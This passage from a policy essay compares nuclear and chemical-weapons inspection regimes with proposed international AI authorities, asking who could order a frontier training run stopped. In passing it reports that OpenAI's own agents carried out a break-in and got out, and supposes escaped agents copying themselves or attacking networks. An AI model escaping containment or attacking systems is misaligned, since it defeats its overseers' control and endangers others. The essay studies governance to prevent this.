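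The United States gave the agency satellite images of two buildings missing from the declaration. They appeared to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea had planted trees to disguise them. Samples of the waste could have shown how much plutonium the country had made, so the agency asked to visit. North Korea refused, claiming the buildings were military. In February 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, formally demanded a special inspection, and North Korea refused that too.

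The board moved quickly, backing Blix on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, about seven weeks after Blix's demand, the board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council took another 40 days to respond, and then only invited North Korea to meet its obligations, without imposing a penalty.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect, but kept obstructing inspectors. In May 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer work out how much plutonium the reactor had produced. On 10 June the board suspended all aid except for medical projects, and three days later North Korea left the agency.

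Diplomacy achieved more than the board had. The United States proposed sanctions, North Korea warned that they would mean war, and the former US president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang to negotiate. In October 1994 the two countries signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme and eventually dismantle it. In return the United States promised fuel oil and a consortium to build two modern power reactors for about $4 billion. Fischer records that American critics complained North Korea was being rewarded for stopping something it should never have done.

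They had a point, but the freeze lasted eight years. IAEA inspectors stayed at the Nyongbyon complex throughout, watching the idle reactor and the plant that extracted plutonium. But they never got into the two disputed buildings and were not watching for uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. In October 2002 US officials said that North Korea had admitted to an enrichment programme, and the oil deliveries soon ended. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), North Korea began cutting the agency's seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out five days later.

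In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT for good. The IAEA's board referred it to the Security Council again on 12 February (Acronym Institute, *North Korea Turns Its Back on NPT in Spiralling Diplomatic Confrontation*, 2003), and again the Council imposed no sanctions. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later, thirteen and a half years after the first referral, the Council imposed its first Chapter VII sanctions over the nuclear programme. North Korea carried out five more tests by September 2017. In June 2025 the IAEA director general was still briefing the board about a programme that his inspectors had not been able to visit since 2009.

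### Iran

With Iran, the board was slower and the Security Council was faster. The IAEA listed many Iranian breaches in November 2003, but its board did not find that these "many failures and breaches" amounted to non-compliance until 24 September 2005. Only one government voted against the finding, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*, but the board set no date for telling the Security Council because European governments wanted to give Iran another chance. The board referred Iran to the Council on 4 February 2006, and Annan (2006), then the UN Secretary-General, passed the file to the Council's members.

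In July 2006 the Security Council legally required Iran to suspend all uranium enrichment. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while bombs use uranium enriched to about 90%. Iran kept enriching, and in December the Council imposed sanctions. It added more in 2007, 2008 and 2010, but by 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

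Iran cut back its nuclear program in return for the lifting of sanctions. Under a 2015 deal with six powers, it removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium, and IAEA inspectors verified both steps. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the agency had reported that Iran was complying, and Iran began breaking the deal's limits a year later.

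The next finding, on 12 June 2025, concerned uranium traces at sites that Iran had never declared. The resolution also found that the director general could not give an assurance that Iran's programme was peaceful, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025). Britain, France, Germany and the United States said in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that questions about the traces had gone unanswered for more than six years. They had also chosen to delay the referral to give Iran more time.

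Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in soon afterwards. Iranian officials accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext. The finding may not have caused the strikes, but a rival government that already wanted to attack could use an AI authority's findings as a pretext too.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, which diplomacy had not closed, but also ended inspectors' access to them. The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, but it can't check.

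UN sanctions on Iran from before the 2015 nuclear deal returned in September 2025, after the European parties used a procedure that no permanent member could veto. The UK government says the four Western powers asked the IAEA board in November to resume regular reports on Iran's compliance with the restored resolutions. A new war began on 28 February 2026. In June the board told Iran to declare its remaining uranium, and on 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report the 2025 finding to the Security Council. Murphy considers concrete action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China voted against.

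Iran has suggested that it can't allow inspections during a war (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). In October, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). As of 19 November, his inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

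| Case | From dispute to finding | From finding to referral | From referral to sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | 7 weeks from the demand for a special inspection | Same day | 13 years 6 months |
| Iran, 2005 | 22 months from the IAEA's list of breaches | 4 months | Nearly 11 months |
| Iran, 2025 | More than 6 years | Nearly 15 months | Old sanctions had already returned before the referral |

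Governments caused most of the long delays. The agency's scientists spotted North Korea's false declaration within months, and its board needed only weeks to act when it wanted to. With Iran, the board waited because its members reasonably hoped for a negotiated settlement, but the delay gave Iran more time to enrich uranium.

### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all 193 member states, including the United States, Russia and China, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, based in The Hague, enforces the ban. By July 2023, its inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared.

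The OPCW also has long experience inspecting private companies, which makes it a better model for AI in one respect. Many ordinary factories handle chemicals that could be used in weapons. Inspectors visited about 240 industrial sites in a typical year before the pandemic. Companies let them in because national laws require it.

A member state that suspects another of a violation can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in the other's territory, declared or not. The suspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the inspection only if three quarters of all 41 member governments, or 31, vote against it within 12 hours. At the IAEA, by contrast, Blix needed a majority of his board to support him, and even with that support he could not get into the buildings.

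Once the inspectors reach the country, it must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours. It can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers. This compromise works reasonably well in a factory, where inspectors can still take a sample from a pipe, but they would learn almost nothing in an AI laboratory if their hosts had logged off the computers.

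No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The accused could also retaliate by requesting an inspection in return. The United States weakened the power in its 1998 law implementing the convention, which allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception.

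The OPCW's greatest success, the removal of Syria's declared chemical weapons, followed an American threat of force. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States prepared to strike Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, helped arrange a deal in which Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical weapons. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council set the timetable, and the UN Security Council made it binding. Within about five weeks Syria had disabled the equipment at its declared production sites. By 23 June 2014 ships had carried away the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

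The last shipment left Syria ten months after the attack, which is very fast for disarmament during a civil war. But Syria had not declared everything. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed its government for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and that November Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. OPCW members responded in 2018 by giving the organisation itself the job of identifying attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Syrian forces also used chlorine, which inspectors could hardly remove because waterworks need it.

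The OPCW, like the IAEA, reaches rung 4. Its members can suspend a violator's rights and recommend joint measures, but they must take grave cases to the Security Council. In Syria, the OPCW helped with rungs 5 and 6 because for a few months the United States and Russia wanted the same outcome.

### Euratom's power over companies

Euratom can go further, because its law applies directly to companies in EU countries. European Commission inspectors can enter civilian nuclear sites, and if a country resists, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for a warrant. In an emergency, the Commission can order the inspection and seek approval afterwards. Euratom also legally owns the plutonium and enriched uranium in the member states' civilian industry, a weak remnant of the American plan of 1946, though companies that acquire these materials properly can use them freely.

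Under Article 83 of the Euratom treaty, the Commission can punish a company that breaks the safeguards rules. In order of severity, it can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, place the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. The last measure could stop a plant completely. These powers cover only civilian work.

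The European Commission used the third of these penalties in 1990 against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a company that made reactor fuel at Lingen in Germany. *Commission Decision 90/413/Euratom* (1 August 1990) found that the company had exported nuclear material without advance notice and had broken the rules on recording changes in its stocks. The Commission placed the company under administration for four months, but only for matters connected with safeguards. The managers kept control of everything else, and the Commission did not order the plant to stop making fuel.

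Article 83 requires the Commission to get the agreement of the company's home government when it chooses the administrators. Germany agreed in a letter of 15 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision 90/465/Euratom* (1990). If Germany had wanted to protect the company, it could have held up the appointment.

The company appealed to the European Court of Justice. Under Article 83, an appeal automatically suspends the penalty, so the Commission had to ask the court to order immediate enforcement. The court ruled on that request on 7 December 1990, more than four months after the Commission's original decision (*Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities*, 1990). It gave its final judgment on 21 January 1993, nearly two and a half years after the Commission's decision (*Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities*,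 1993).

The delay mattered little in a dispute about records, but it would be serious if it let a laboratory finish a dangerous training run while its appeal was pending. The AI Act avoids this problem because an appeal doesn't automatically suspend a decision. The Lingen case was also an easy test of Euratom's power, because the company went to court instead of defying the Commission, and its government cooperated.

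### What made a stop possible, and where AI differs

International inspectors have rarely forced anybody to stop. Iraq accepted limits after losing a war, Syria did so because it feared American missiles, and North Korea and Iran did so in exchange for money or relief from sanctions. Inspectors were still essential, because neither side would have trusted such a bargain without someone to check it. An AI authority would probably need similar outside pressure or incentives to stop a determined government, but could expect more obedience from a company whose own government supported the order.

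It also helped that uranium is a physical material. Inspectors can weigh it, seal it in a container and notice if someone breaks the seal, and a country that ships its uranium abroad no longer has it. A trained AI model is a file, so a developer could hand over one copy and keep another. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fit on a pocket-sized drive. Nuclear methods are much better suited to the large computers used to train frontier models than to the models themselves, so a stop order would be most reliable before training had finished.

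Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI is unlikely because verifying a broad ban is practically impossible. He pointed to the secrecy of advanced projects, the huge number of users and the speed at which the technology spreads. His argument is convincing for software that millions of people already have, but weaker for frontier training runs, which only a few developers can afford and which need far more computing equipment than an ordinary user owns.

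Kozyulin also mentions dual use, meaning that the same technology serves peaceful and military purposes. Uranium is dual-use too, but inspectors can measure its enrichment level, and enrichment to 60% is hard to explain by peaceful use. AI is more like chlorine, in that no single measurement separates its peaceful uses from its harmful ones. A model that helps a chemist design a medicine may help another user design a poison. The authority would need to test what a model can do, and experts could disagree about the results.

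Speed would be a problem even if everyone agreed on the tests. A training run can last a few months, so an authority that reached a finding in seven weeks, as the IAEA's board did with North Korea, might still be in time, but one that spent 15 months on the referral alone would be too late. An AI agent that has already escaped can copy itself or attack a network within hours, before even the OPCW's challenge inspectors could reach the building.

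Nuclear controls can also survive some failures. The notes to the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It credit the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear-armed countries down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built bombs outside it. The notes argue that AI would allow no such exceptions, because a single superintelligent system could be as dangerous as a full nuclear war. If that is right, an AI authority with the IAEA's record would fall far short. But if the main danger is misuse of many less powerful systems, an authority that stopped most of them would still be worth having.

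A private AI company has no army and depends on banks, electricity suppliers and courts, so its home government can halt it much more easily than the IAEA could halt North Korea. But most of these companies are in the United States and China, two of the five countries that the NPT allowed to keep nuclear weapons. The IAEA has never had to make either country give up a weapon, and the 1946 plan, which would eventually have required the United States to do so, was never adopted.

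## The main designs for an AI authority

Designs for an AI authority differ over who could order a laboratory to stop. Suppose inspectors find, halfway through a training run in California, that the model can already help an amateur make a biological weapon. Some designs would leave the order to the US government, and others to an international body or a network of testing institutes. The most radical would allow only one laboratory in the world to build such models, so the Californian run would have been illegal from the start.

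Several of these designs date from 2023, soon after ChatGPT made AI a political issue. They were first attempts, and most of their authors have since changed or extended them.

### An inspectorate that leaves the stopping to governments

OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the best-known proposal in May 2023. They wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Every project above a certain level of capability or compute would be subject to an international authority that would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and "place restrictions on degrees of deployment and levels of security", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. They suggested that companies could first adopt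 the authority's likely rules voluntarily, and that individual countries could then turn them into law.

For finished models, an authority that could restrict deployment would be on rung 5 of the ladder. OpenAI's leaders, however, compared it to the IAEA, whose powers mostly stop at rung 4.

Altman has repeatedly referred to the IAEA, but the powers he suggests for an AI authority have varied. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, he said the world might need a similar body that could respond rapidly to change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In June, OpenAI wrote that an international organisation should let the world slow frontier development when needed. Such a body could order a slowdown or only help governments agree on one. On 2 July, in the Financial Times, Altman proposed a forum led by the United States where governments would meet independent technical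 experts. Chesterman and Hall (2026) pointed out in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that he did not mention the UN.

Altman's latest version comes from a private meeting with OpenAI's staff in the week of 13 October, which the news site The Information reported from unnamed sources. He described three ways the AI race could end and reportedly preferred an agency like the IAEA. It would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the use of compute around the world, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026). These are inspection powers, on rung 3. An audit stops a release only if somebody can act on a bad result, and the reports of the meeting do not identify who that would be.

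The agency would depend on cooperation from the countries that build frontier models, including China, according to Inc. Russia. Altman complained that there were few proposals for a speed limit on AI and hardly any workable ones. OpenAI plans to decide within a year which of the three paths to support.

He also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. This can be consistent with wanting an international watchdog, because a company that would lose customers by slowing down alone has a good reason to want a rule that slows everybody down. Such a company may also like a rule that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

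Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, were both involved in the work of the UN's High-level Advisory Body. They want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which committed governments could start together with scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies. They think Britain, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states are among the countries that could start it, and that the United States and China could join later. The agency would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, and help governments build up their regulators and share information about frontier risks.

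Chesterman and Hall rule out licensing every model. The agency's powers would go no higher than rung 2, its work on standards, so the US government alone would decide what to do about the Californian run.

The scientists who signed the open letter of 13 October also asked for a body without the power to stop projects. They came from 34 countries and were worried about AI systems capable of cyberattacks. CNA reports that they argued voluntary commitments were not enough and wanted developers to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments worked on a more formal system. The body's containment standards and its incident registry, which the scientists thought should eventually be public, are on rungs 1 and 2. The independent oversight they asked for would be on rung 3 if the new body carried it out.

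Yoshua Bengio, one of the signatories, had asked for more in October 2023, when he and other experts called for a treaty with worldwide limits on training compute and a commission to monitor compliance (PRWeb, *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*, 2023). The 2026 request may be narrower because the Hugging Face break-in gave governments a specific failure to fix. Governments can agree on a containment standard without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is in general.

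An inspectorate can prove that a project is dangerous, but it can't stop the project if the government does nothing. The IAEA was in that position with North Korea for years. Whether the Californian laboratory was stopped would depend on the US government. In his September speech to the Security Council, Kratsios urged governments to develop their own expertise and to limit international cooperation to sharing good practice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

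Chesterman and Hall reply that waiting for every country to agree would mean paralysis, and that building safeguards before a disaster is nearly always cheaper than repairing the damage. They also see the conflict over AI as mainly between governments and companies, since governments on all sides are struggling with technology in private hands. If they are right, an inspectorate could achieve a lot, because a government can give itself the legal power to stop a laboratory but may not know what the laboratory is doing. An inspectorate would achieve little with a government that knows about the danger and wants the model anyway.

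### Certifying countries

In 2023 Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and his colleagues proposed putting pressure on such a government through an International AI Organization, which would certify countries instead of companies or models. Its members would be states that accepted common minimum standards. The organisation would check whether each country's regulator supervised AI developers properly, and the regulator would still deal with the developers directly.

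Certified countries would ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods were made with AI. They could also refuse to sell those countries AI inputs, such as specialised chips. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so a country that broke either ban might lose its certificate.

Civil aviation already works partly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and countries can restrict airlines whose home regulator falls short. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet those standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the agency found Mexico compliant again in September 2023.

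The AI organisation would reach rung 4, because it could find that a country was failing in its duties, but it could not order the Californian laboratory to stop. If the US regulator ignored the dangerous run, the organisation could withdraw the country's certificate, and other members would then stop buying American AI products. The laboratory would probably object, and so would other American AI companies, which would lose sales despite having done nothing wrong.

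The penalty is therefore very blunt. Mexico's economy is much smaller than that of the United States, and few countries could afford to cut off American AI products over one training run. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods were made with AI. In 2023 the range might have been limited, but companies now use AI to write software and design machines, so a strict import ban could cover a large share of world trade. The ban might also have no effect on a laboratory that sold nothing abroad.

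Supporters can answer that the organisation would rarely have to withdraw a certificate, because the threat of withdrawal would lead companies to lobby their own government for a competent regulator. Governments would also not have to let foreign inspectors into their laboratories. This is a good argument for countries that depend on exports and already want to follow the rules, but it is weaker for the two countries where most frontier developers work.

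An international group of scientists proposed something similar in September 2024. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a body that would ensure that states adopt minimum safety measures, including a register of models and "tripwires" (warning signs that call for action). The body could later enforce these measures by making market access depend on compliance. Fortune (2024) reports that the scientists wanted the body, in the long term, to prevent the development of models that posed risks to the world. This aim is more ambitious than certification, although the means are much the same.

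In 2025 Trager, Ben Harack and many others published *Verification for International AI Governance*, on how countries could check one another. Certification needs such checks as much as any other design, because a country whose regulator looks excellent on paper could still run a secret AI project on a military base.

### A treaty that caps AI development

A government could also commit in advance to banning the most powerful models, which would avoid a dispute over each one. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) presents a treaty of this kind, drafted with Akash Wasil and open to any state. Members would ban developing or using AI systems above a compute cap, including by their own armed forces, and regulate systems just below it. They would also explicitly ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute these used.

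Each government would need an emergency plan for halting a training run before or immediately after it crossed the cap, and would have to rehearse it regularly. Members would report to the UN Security Council anyone they suspected of developing highly dangerous AI. They would also declare where they kept large concentrations of advanced chips.

The draft treaty would only commit its members to negotiate "in good faith" to create an authority. The future agency would check compliance, adjust the cap and study how to control very powerful AI. It could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely itself. The agency would reach rung 3 and also have a say over the rules. National governments would issue stop orders, so the United States would have to halt the Californian run if it had joined the treaty and the run exceeded the cap.

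Promises to negotiate in good faith have a poor record. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons promised in the same words to pursue disarmament, and all five still have them more than 50 years after the treaty came into force. Miotti offers the text as a template. If the talks on an agency dragged on, the emergency drills would still be useful, because a government that has practised shutting down a data centre will do it faster. But nobody would be checking whether members were keeping the ban.

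Miotti later tried to fill this gap. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he wrote with Tolga Bilge and others, proposes an international commission to set the limits, a joint laboratory, and a tribunal to settle disputes.

### MIRI's agreement between the United States and China

The most detailed design of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text, which shares much of its wording with the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, possibly for decades, while letting them keep using existing AI.

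Any country could join the agreement, but an Executive Council would run it, and the Council's only members at first would be the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general, whom the Council would appoint for four years and could dismiss. The agreement would ban the largest training runs, require approval for medium-sized ones, and leave small ones alone. It would also restrict research into better training methods, which could let a developer build a dangerous model with less compute.

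The power to stop a project is split between these bodies and the member governments.

| Decision | Who takes it | Who can block or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Let a mid-sized training run begin | American and Chinese inspectors, in writing | Either country's inspectors |
| Pause a mid-sized run | The technical body | The United States or China |
| Exempt a project it considers safe from the cap | The technical body | The United States or China |
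| Change the compute limits in an emergency | The director-general, for 30 days | The change lapses unless the Council approves it |
| Inspect a suspected site at short notice | The Council, by consensus | The United States or China |
| Rule that a country broke the agreement | The Council | The United States or China |
| Amend the agreement | The Council, by consensus | The United States or China; other members can only make suggestions |
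| Halt a banned run and punish the developer | The government of the country where it happens | The Council can respond if that government fails to act |
| Impose sanctions or use force | Individual member states | The Council reviews any use of force |

The technical body reaches rung 5 because it can order a pause when monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. It can pause a whole class of training runs at once. But each Council member can veto its decisions. If the Californian run was below the cap, a Chinese inspector could have refused to let it begin. Once the run was under way, the technical body could order a pause, and the United States could veto the order.

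India would have no veto, so the technical body could pause a run at an Indian laboratory as long as neither the United States nor China objected. India could ask the Council to discuss its concerns, but the Council could amend the agreement without India's consent. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a government gets a vote on a tighter timetable, though it can be outvoted.

If the Californian run was above the cap, the technical body would not need to issue an order, because the United States would already have promised to prevent it and would have to stop it under its own law. MIRI's design relies mainly on the ban on runs above the cap, and the stop order is for smaller runs that turn out to be more dangerous than expected.

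Member governments would keep most of the practical tasks. They would find the large groups of AI chips on their territory and move them into places inspectors can visit. They would set up a national agency to penalise banned research, and use their intelligence services to look for secret projects elsewhere. A government could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large AI computers.

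The obvious weakness is that two rivals would have to accept each other's inspectors and give up a race that each hopes to win. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. When they republished the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will did not exist. They also accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, and would cost the industry money.

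They reply that a smaller deal would not work. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, the pause might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They give the United States and China control of the Council because no agreement can work without them, and because a small Council can change the rules quickly. This is realistic, but it lets the countries most likely to need stopping block any decision to stop them.

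Whether it is worth going decades without better AI depends mostly on how likely one thinks extinction is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance is unacceptable, and few people would board a plane with those odds of crashing. Somebody who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably think the delay would do more harm than good, perhaps by holding back medicines that better AI might help to find.

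### One permitted developer

In October 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Member states would jointly fund the consortium and share the benefits. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI, and its members would forbid everyone else to try. Companies could still make narrower systems, such as a program that reads X-rays.

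Like the similar American plan of 1946 for nuclear plants, this design has the advantage that any private frontier project would be a violation, whatever its purpose. MAGIC could halt its own work at any time, but it would depend on member governments to enforce the ban elsewhere, so the US government would have to close the Californian project.

Other plans combine a joint laboratory with an upper limit on AI development that applies even to that laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes Tolga Bilge's proposed treaty, under which a Joint AI Safety Laboratory would build models above one compute limit and nobody could build models above a second, higher one. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would have a joint laboratory take over a model's development when its risk exceeded a "tolerable" level. If the risk was unacceptable, nobody could develop the model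 until adequate safety measures existed.

People often call a joint laboratory a "CERN for AI", after the European centre for particle physics near Geneva. The name can mislead, because CERN pools its members' money and equipment but has no power to close a rival's particle accelerator. The experts who signed the open letter of October 2023 wanted a CERN for AI safety as a large shared research effort, and asked for a treaty and a separate commission to restrain other developers.

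The second ending that Altman described to his staff in October 2026 is more like a merger. He called it the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had talked about a CERN for AI about ten years earlier. The leading laboratories would join or work under a single organisation, which would supply models to the participating countries. This would remove the competition between those laboratories, but outsiders could still start new laboratories unless governments banned them.

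OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Infobae describes as a reduced version of the Demis plan. The three companies would stay separate, so it resembles an industry-run inspectorate more than a joint laboratory. They took the idea from FINRA, the private body that supervises stockbrokers in the United States, and plan to launch the authority in late 2026 or early 2027. Inc. Russia reports that they have not agreed on key questions. Meta and Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would protect the biggest laboratories from smaller competitors.

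FINRA can expel a broker from the business because American law requires most brokers to join it. Without a similar law for AI, a developer could avoid the new authority's rules by not joining.

The strongest case for a single developer is that it would have nobody to race. If a test result worried its scientists, they could spend a year investigating without losing customers to a rival. But a monopoly removes the competitors who might notice its mistakes. Scher and colleagues reject joint projects for now because nobody knows how to make superintelligence reliably share human values. A joint project would also judge the safety of its own work, and its members might be reluctant to stop it after spending billions.

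The MAGIC paper describes a safe arrangement but does not try to show that states would agree to the ban, and it leaves the politics to others. Miotti's later *A Narrow Path* keeps the joint laboratory but adds a separate commission, so at least the laboratory would not set the limits itself.

Altman's third ending is a monopoly without a treaty. One company builds AI that can improve itself, grows far richer than its rivals and cuts off their access to chips. He told staff that he found this outcome "terrible" and had included it for completeness. He called it the "Eliezer plan", after MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, although Yudkowsky campaigns to stop anyone from building such a system.

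### A treaty that waits for a danger sign

*International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Otto Barten and two co-authors, reviews many of these proposals and offers its own, the conditional treaty. Developers could continue to build frontier models, but would need rigorous oversight above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the model, the company's protection against theft and how its managers handle risk. Development would have to pause only if the auditors found the risks unacceptable, whereas MIRI wants to halt it now.

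The treaty would give the power to order a pause to an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models. The proposal's list of these institutes, from early 2025, covered Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but not China. The network would be on rung 5, with member states responsible for carrying out its decisions. It could tell the Californian laboratory to pause, and the US government would have to make sure the laboratory complied.

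These institutes are a long way from having that power. Britain's AI Security Institute is among the most experienced, but it depends on others for access to American models. Until 11 October 2026, according to CNA, the Trump administration was blocking American laboratories from giving it early access for safety tests. The existing network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, compares ways of measuring AI and would have to change a great deal before it could stop a training run.

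The institutes would also rely on tests that can miss a danger. The British institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Two institutes could examine the same model and disagree, so the treaty would need a rule for such cases.

Its supporters reply that states could adopt some of the audits immediately and improve the rest as the research advances. A government might also find the treaty easier to sign, because it would not have to give up anything until there was evidence of danger. MIRI's researchers object to waiting for that evidence, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and after someone has trained a dangerous model, the authority has to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains another.

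The July break-in supports both sides. It was a serious warning without a catastrophe, which is what a conditional treaty is meant to act on. But OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers only after they had got out. If a more capable system got out, it might be too late to stop it.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Members | Highest rung for the international body | Who could stop the Californian run | Main weakness |
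|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's authority (2023) | Not specified; it would cover every project above a threshold | 5, for deployment | The US government during training; the authority could restrict release | It needs a power that the IAEA has never had |
| International AI Agency (2026) | Committed states, with scientists, companies and civil society | 2 | The US government | It can only inform and advise |
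| The scientists' body (2026) | Not specified | 2, or 3 if it also inspects | The US government | It deals with containment, not with whether to build a model |
| Certification of countries (2023) | States that accept minimum standards | 4 | The US government, under pressure from trading partners | Few countries could afford to cut off a large economy |
| Compute-cap treaty (2023) | Any state | None at first, 3 later | The US government | Its agency depends on later negotiations |
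| MIRI's agreement (2025) | Any state, with the United States and China in charge | 5 | The technical body, unless the United States vetoed the order | Two rivals have to agree |
| MAGIC (2023) | States that ban all other developers | 6 inside its own laboratory, none outside it | The US government, by enforcing the ban | Nobody independent checks the only developer |
| Conditional treaty (2025) | States with testing institutes | 5 | The network of institutes, through the US government | Tests may miss the danger |

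States could start with one design and move to another later. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical six-stage route to their agreement. In the first stage, the United States and China would issue a joint declaration and start tracking AI chips. In the second, they would open secure lines between their officials and notify each other of major training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The full agreement would take effect only in the fourth. The last two stages would be for making superintelligence safe and then building it. The early stages do not need a stop order, and an agency like Chesterman and Hall's could do some of the work.

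However, a step-by-step approach can stall. The IAEA began work in 1957, and its members have never given it the power to order a country to stop. Delay may also make the authority's job harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for five years, the same model would need about 1/243 of the compute, and the authority would have to monitor far smaller computers.

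This is a good reason to start with a cap, but it does not make the United States or China more willing to accept one. The first stage has at most begun. AI was on the agenda when Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September 2026. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, Hürriyet Daily News reports.

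## What would trigger a stop order

In the Californian example, the inspectors already knew that the model was dangerous. A real authority would often know less, so its treaty would have to define how much evidence it needs to order a halt. There are four main possible triggers, and each would sometimes stop a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

| Trigger | What the authority looks at | When it can know |
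|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The amount of calculation in a training run | Before the run starts |
| Capability threshold | The model's results in tests | Once a partly trained model exists |
| Serious incident | Something that has gone wrong | Afterwards |
| Failure to show safety | The developer's own evidence | Before each new stage of the project |

### Counting the calculations

Compute gives the earliest warning, because a developer can estimate it before switching on a single chip. The usual estimate for a language model is:

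C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024, therefore needs:

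6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N should count only the parameters in use. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results, so an authority would have to add that stage separately.

MIRI's proposed agreement between the United States and China contains these limits:

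| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
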